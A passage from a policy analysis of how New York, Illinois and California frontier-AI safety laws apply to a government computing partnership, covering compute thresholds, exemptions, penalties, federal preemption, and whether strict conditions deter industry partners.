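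Most researchers' projects would also be too small. Suppose each original chip sustains 400 trillion calculations per second, a realistic rate for an NVIDIA H100. Researchers using all 2,000 of their chips on one model would need about four years to reach 10²⁶ calculations. The company's 30,000 new chips could do it in 24 days. The laws would therefore cover a model the company trained for itself much sooner than anything researchers trained on the public share.

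A project well below that size can still be dangerous. A team that retrains someone else's published model may need very little computing, and the definitions appear to count only developers that do the original large-scale training. New York and Illinois require a new filing when a model changes owner, but under the same definitions, a buyer that has never done such training may not count as a frontier developer. If the buyer acquires the whole company instead, the developer still exists and keeps its duties.

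Public bodies are mostly outside the laws too. New York and Illinois define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organization, and all three states exclude risks from lawful federal activity. New York also exempts colleges' academic research and, by name, Empire AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no explicit exemption for academic institutions. But California's law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. A federal agreement that required secrecy could therefore override a duty to publish, but an agreement that did not mention safety would leave the law's duties in place.

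The states' remedies are limited. Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which apply to large developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. At our company's site, that fine would equal about ten days' revenue from the researchers' 2,000 chips, so a company that broke its promise to reserve them would soon earn more by selling their time than it paid in the fine. A computing agreement should base penalties on the value of the hours the company fails to provide.

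None of the laws requires a developer to share computing time, publish weights or treat competitors equally. Their transparency rules mainly cover documents about risk, and all three states keep incident reports out of public records. The laws can replace some safety conditions for the largest developers, but not openness conditions.

A federal law could override state AI safety laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers. An agency that relied on state law instead of its own agreement could lose its safety conditions without changing anything itself.

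### Do strict conditions drive partners away?

A company with scarce chips can usually find customers who ask for less than a government does. If an agency demands free hours, audits, control over sales and a share of every expansion, the company may decline to take part. Researchers' rights would then be useless because the computers would not be built. The agency might have to buy its own machines or rent more time from commercial clouds, which Stanford HAI found much more expensive for continuous use.

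Some evidence supports this concern. Dialog would not promise to carry only research traffic, telecommunications companies had little reason to accept Senator Inouye's plan for free capacity, and Verisign refused to lower its prices in 2024.

Other companies have accepted significant conditions. IBM and MCI contributed heavily to the NSFNET backbone, which used open standards and limited commercial use. Contractors run the Energy Department's laboratories under detailed security rules. Technology companies donate to NAIRR even though researchers must publish their results.

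These are individual cases, and a company that never bids leaves little record of why. Still, they suggest that payment matters more to companies than the number of rules. The laboratory contractors earn fees and the E-rate reimburses carriers for school discounts, while Inouye asked companies to give up capacity without payment. NAIRR's openness rule places little burden on a cloud company because it applies to the researchers.

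Checking compliance can also be inexpensive. The NAIRR Task Force budgeted $5 million a year for outside evaluation of the program and its Operating Entity, a little over 1 percent of the program's average annual cost. Reserving a share for researchers costs far more. In our example, extending the researchers' 20 percent share to the whole site would raise the company's lost sales from $35 million to $456 million a year, which could easily persuade it to install the extra chips elsewhere.

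The government's freedom to end an award early may deter companies more than an audit would. A company that invests in buildings and power lines needs to know how long the agency will pay. If the agency can end the award whenever its priorities change, the company may demand more money or refuse duties that continue after the award ends. The agency could offer a fixed payment for early termination in exchange for those duties.

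The agency could also ask each bidder for two prices, one with a reserved share of later expansions and one without. The difference would show what that condition costs before the agency decides whether to insist on it.
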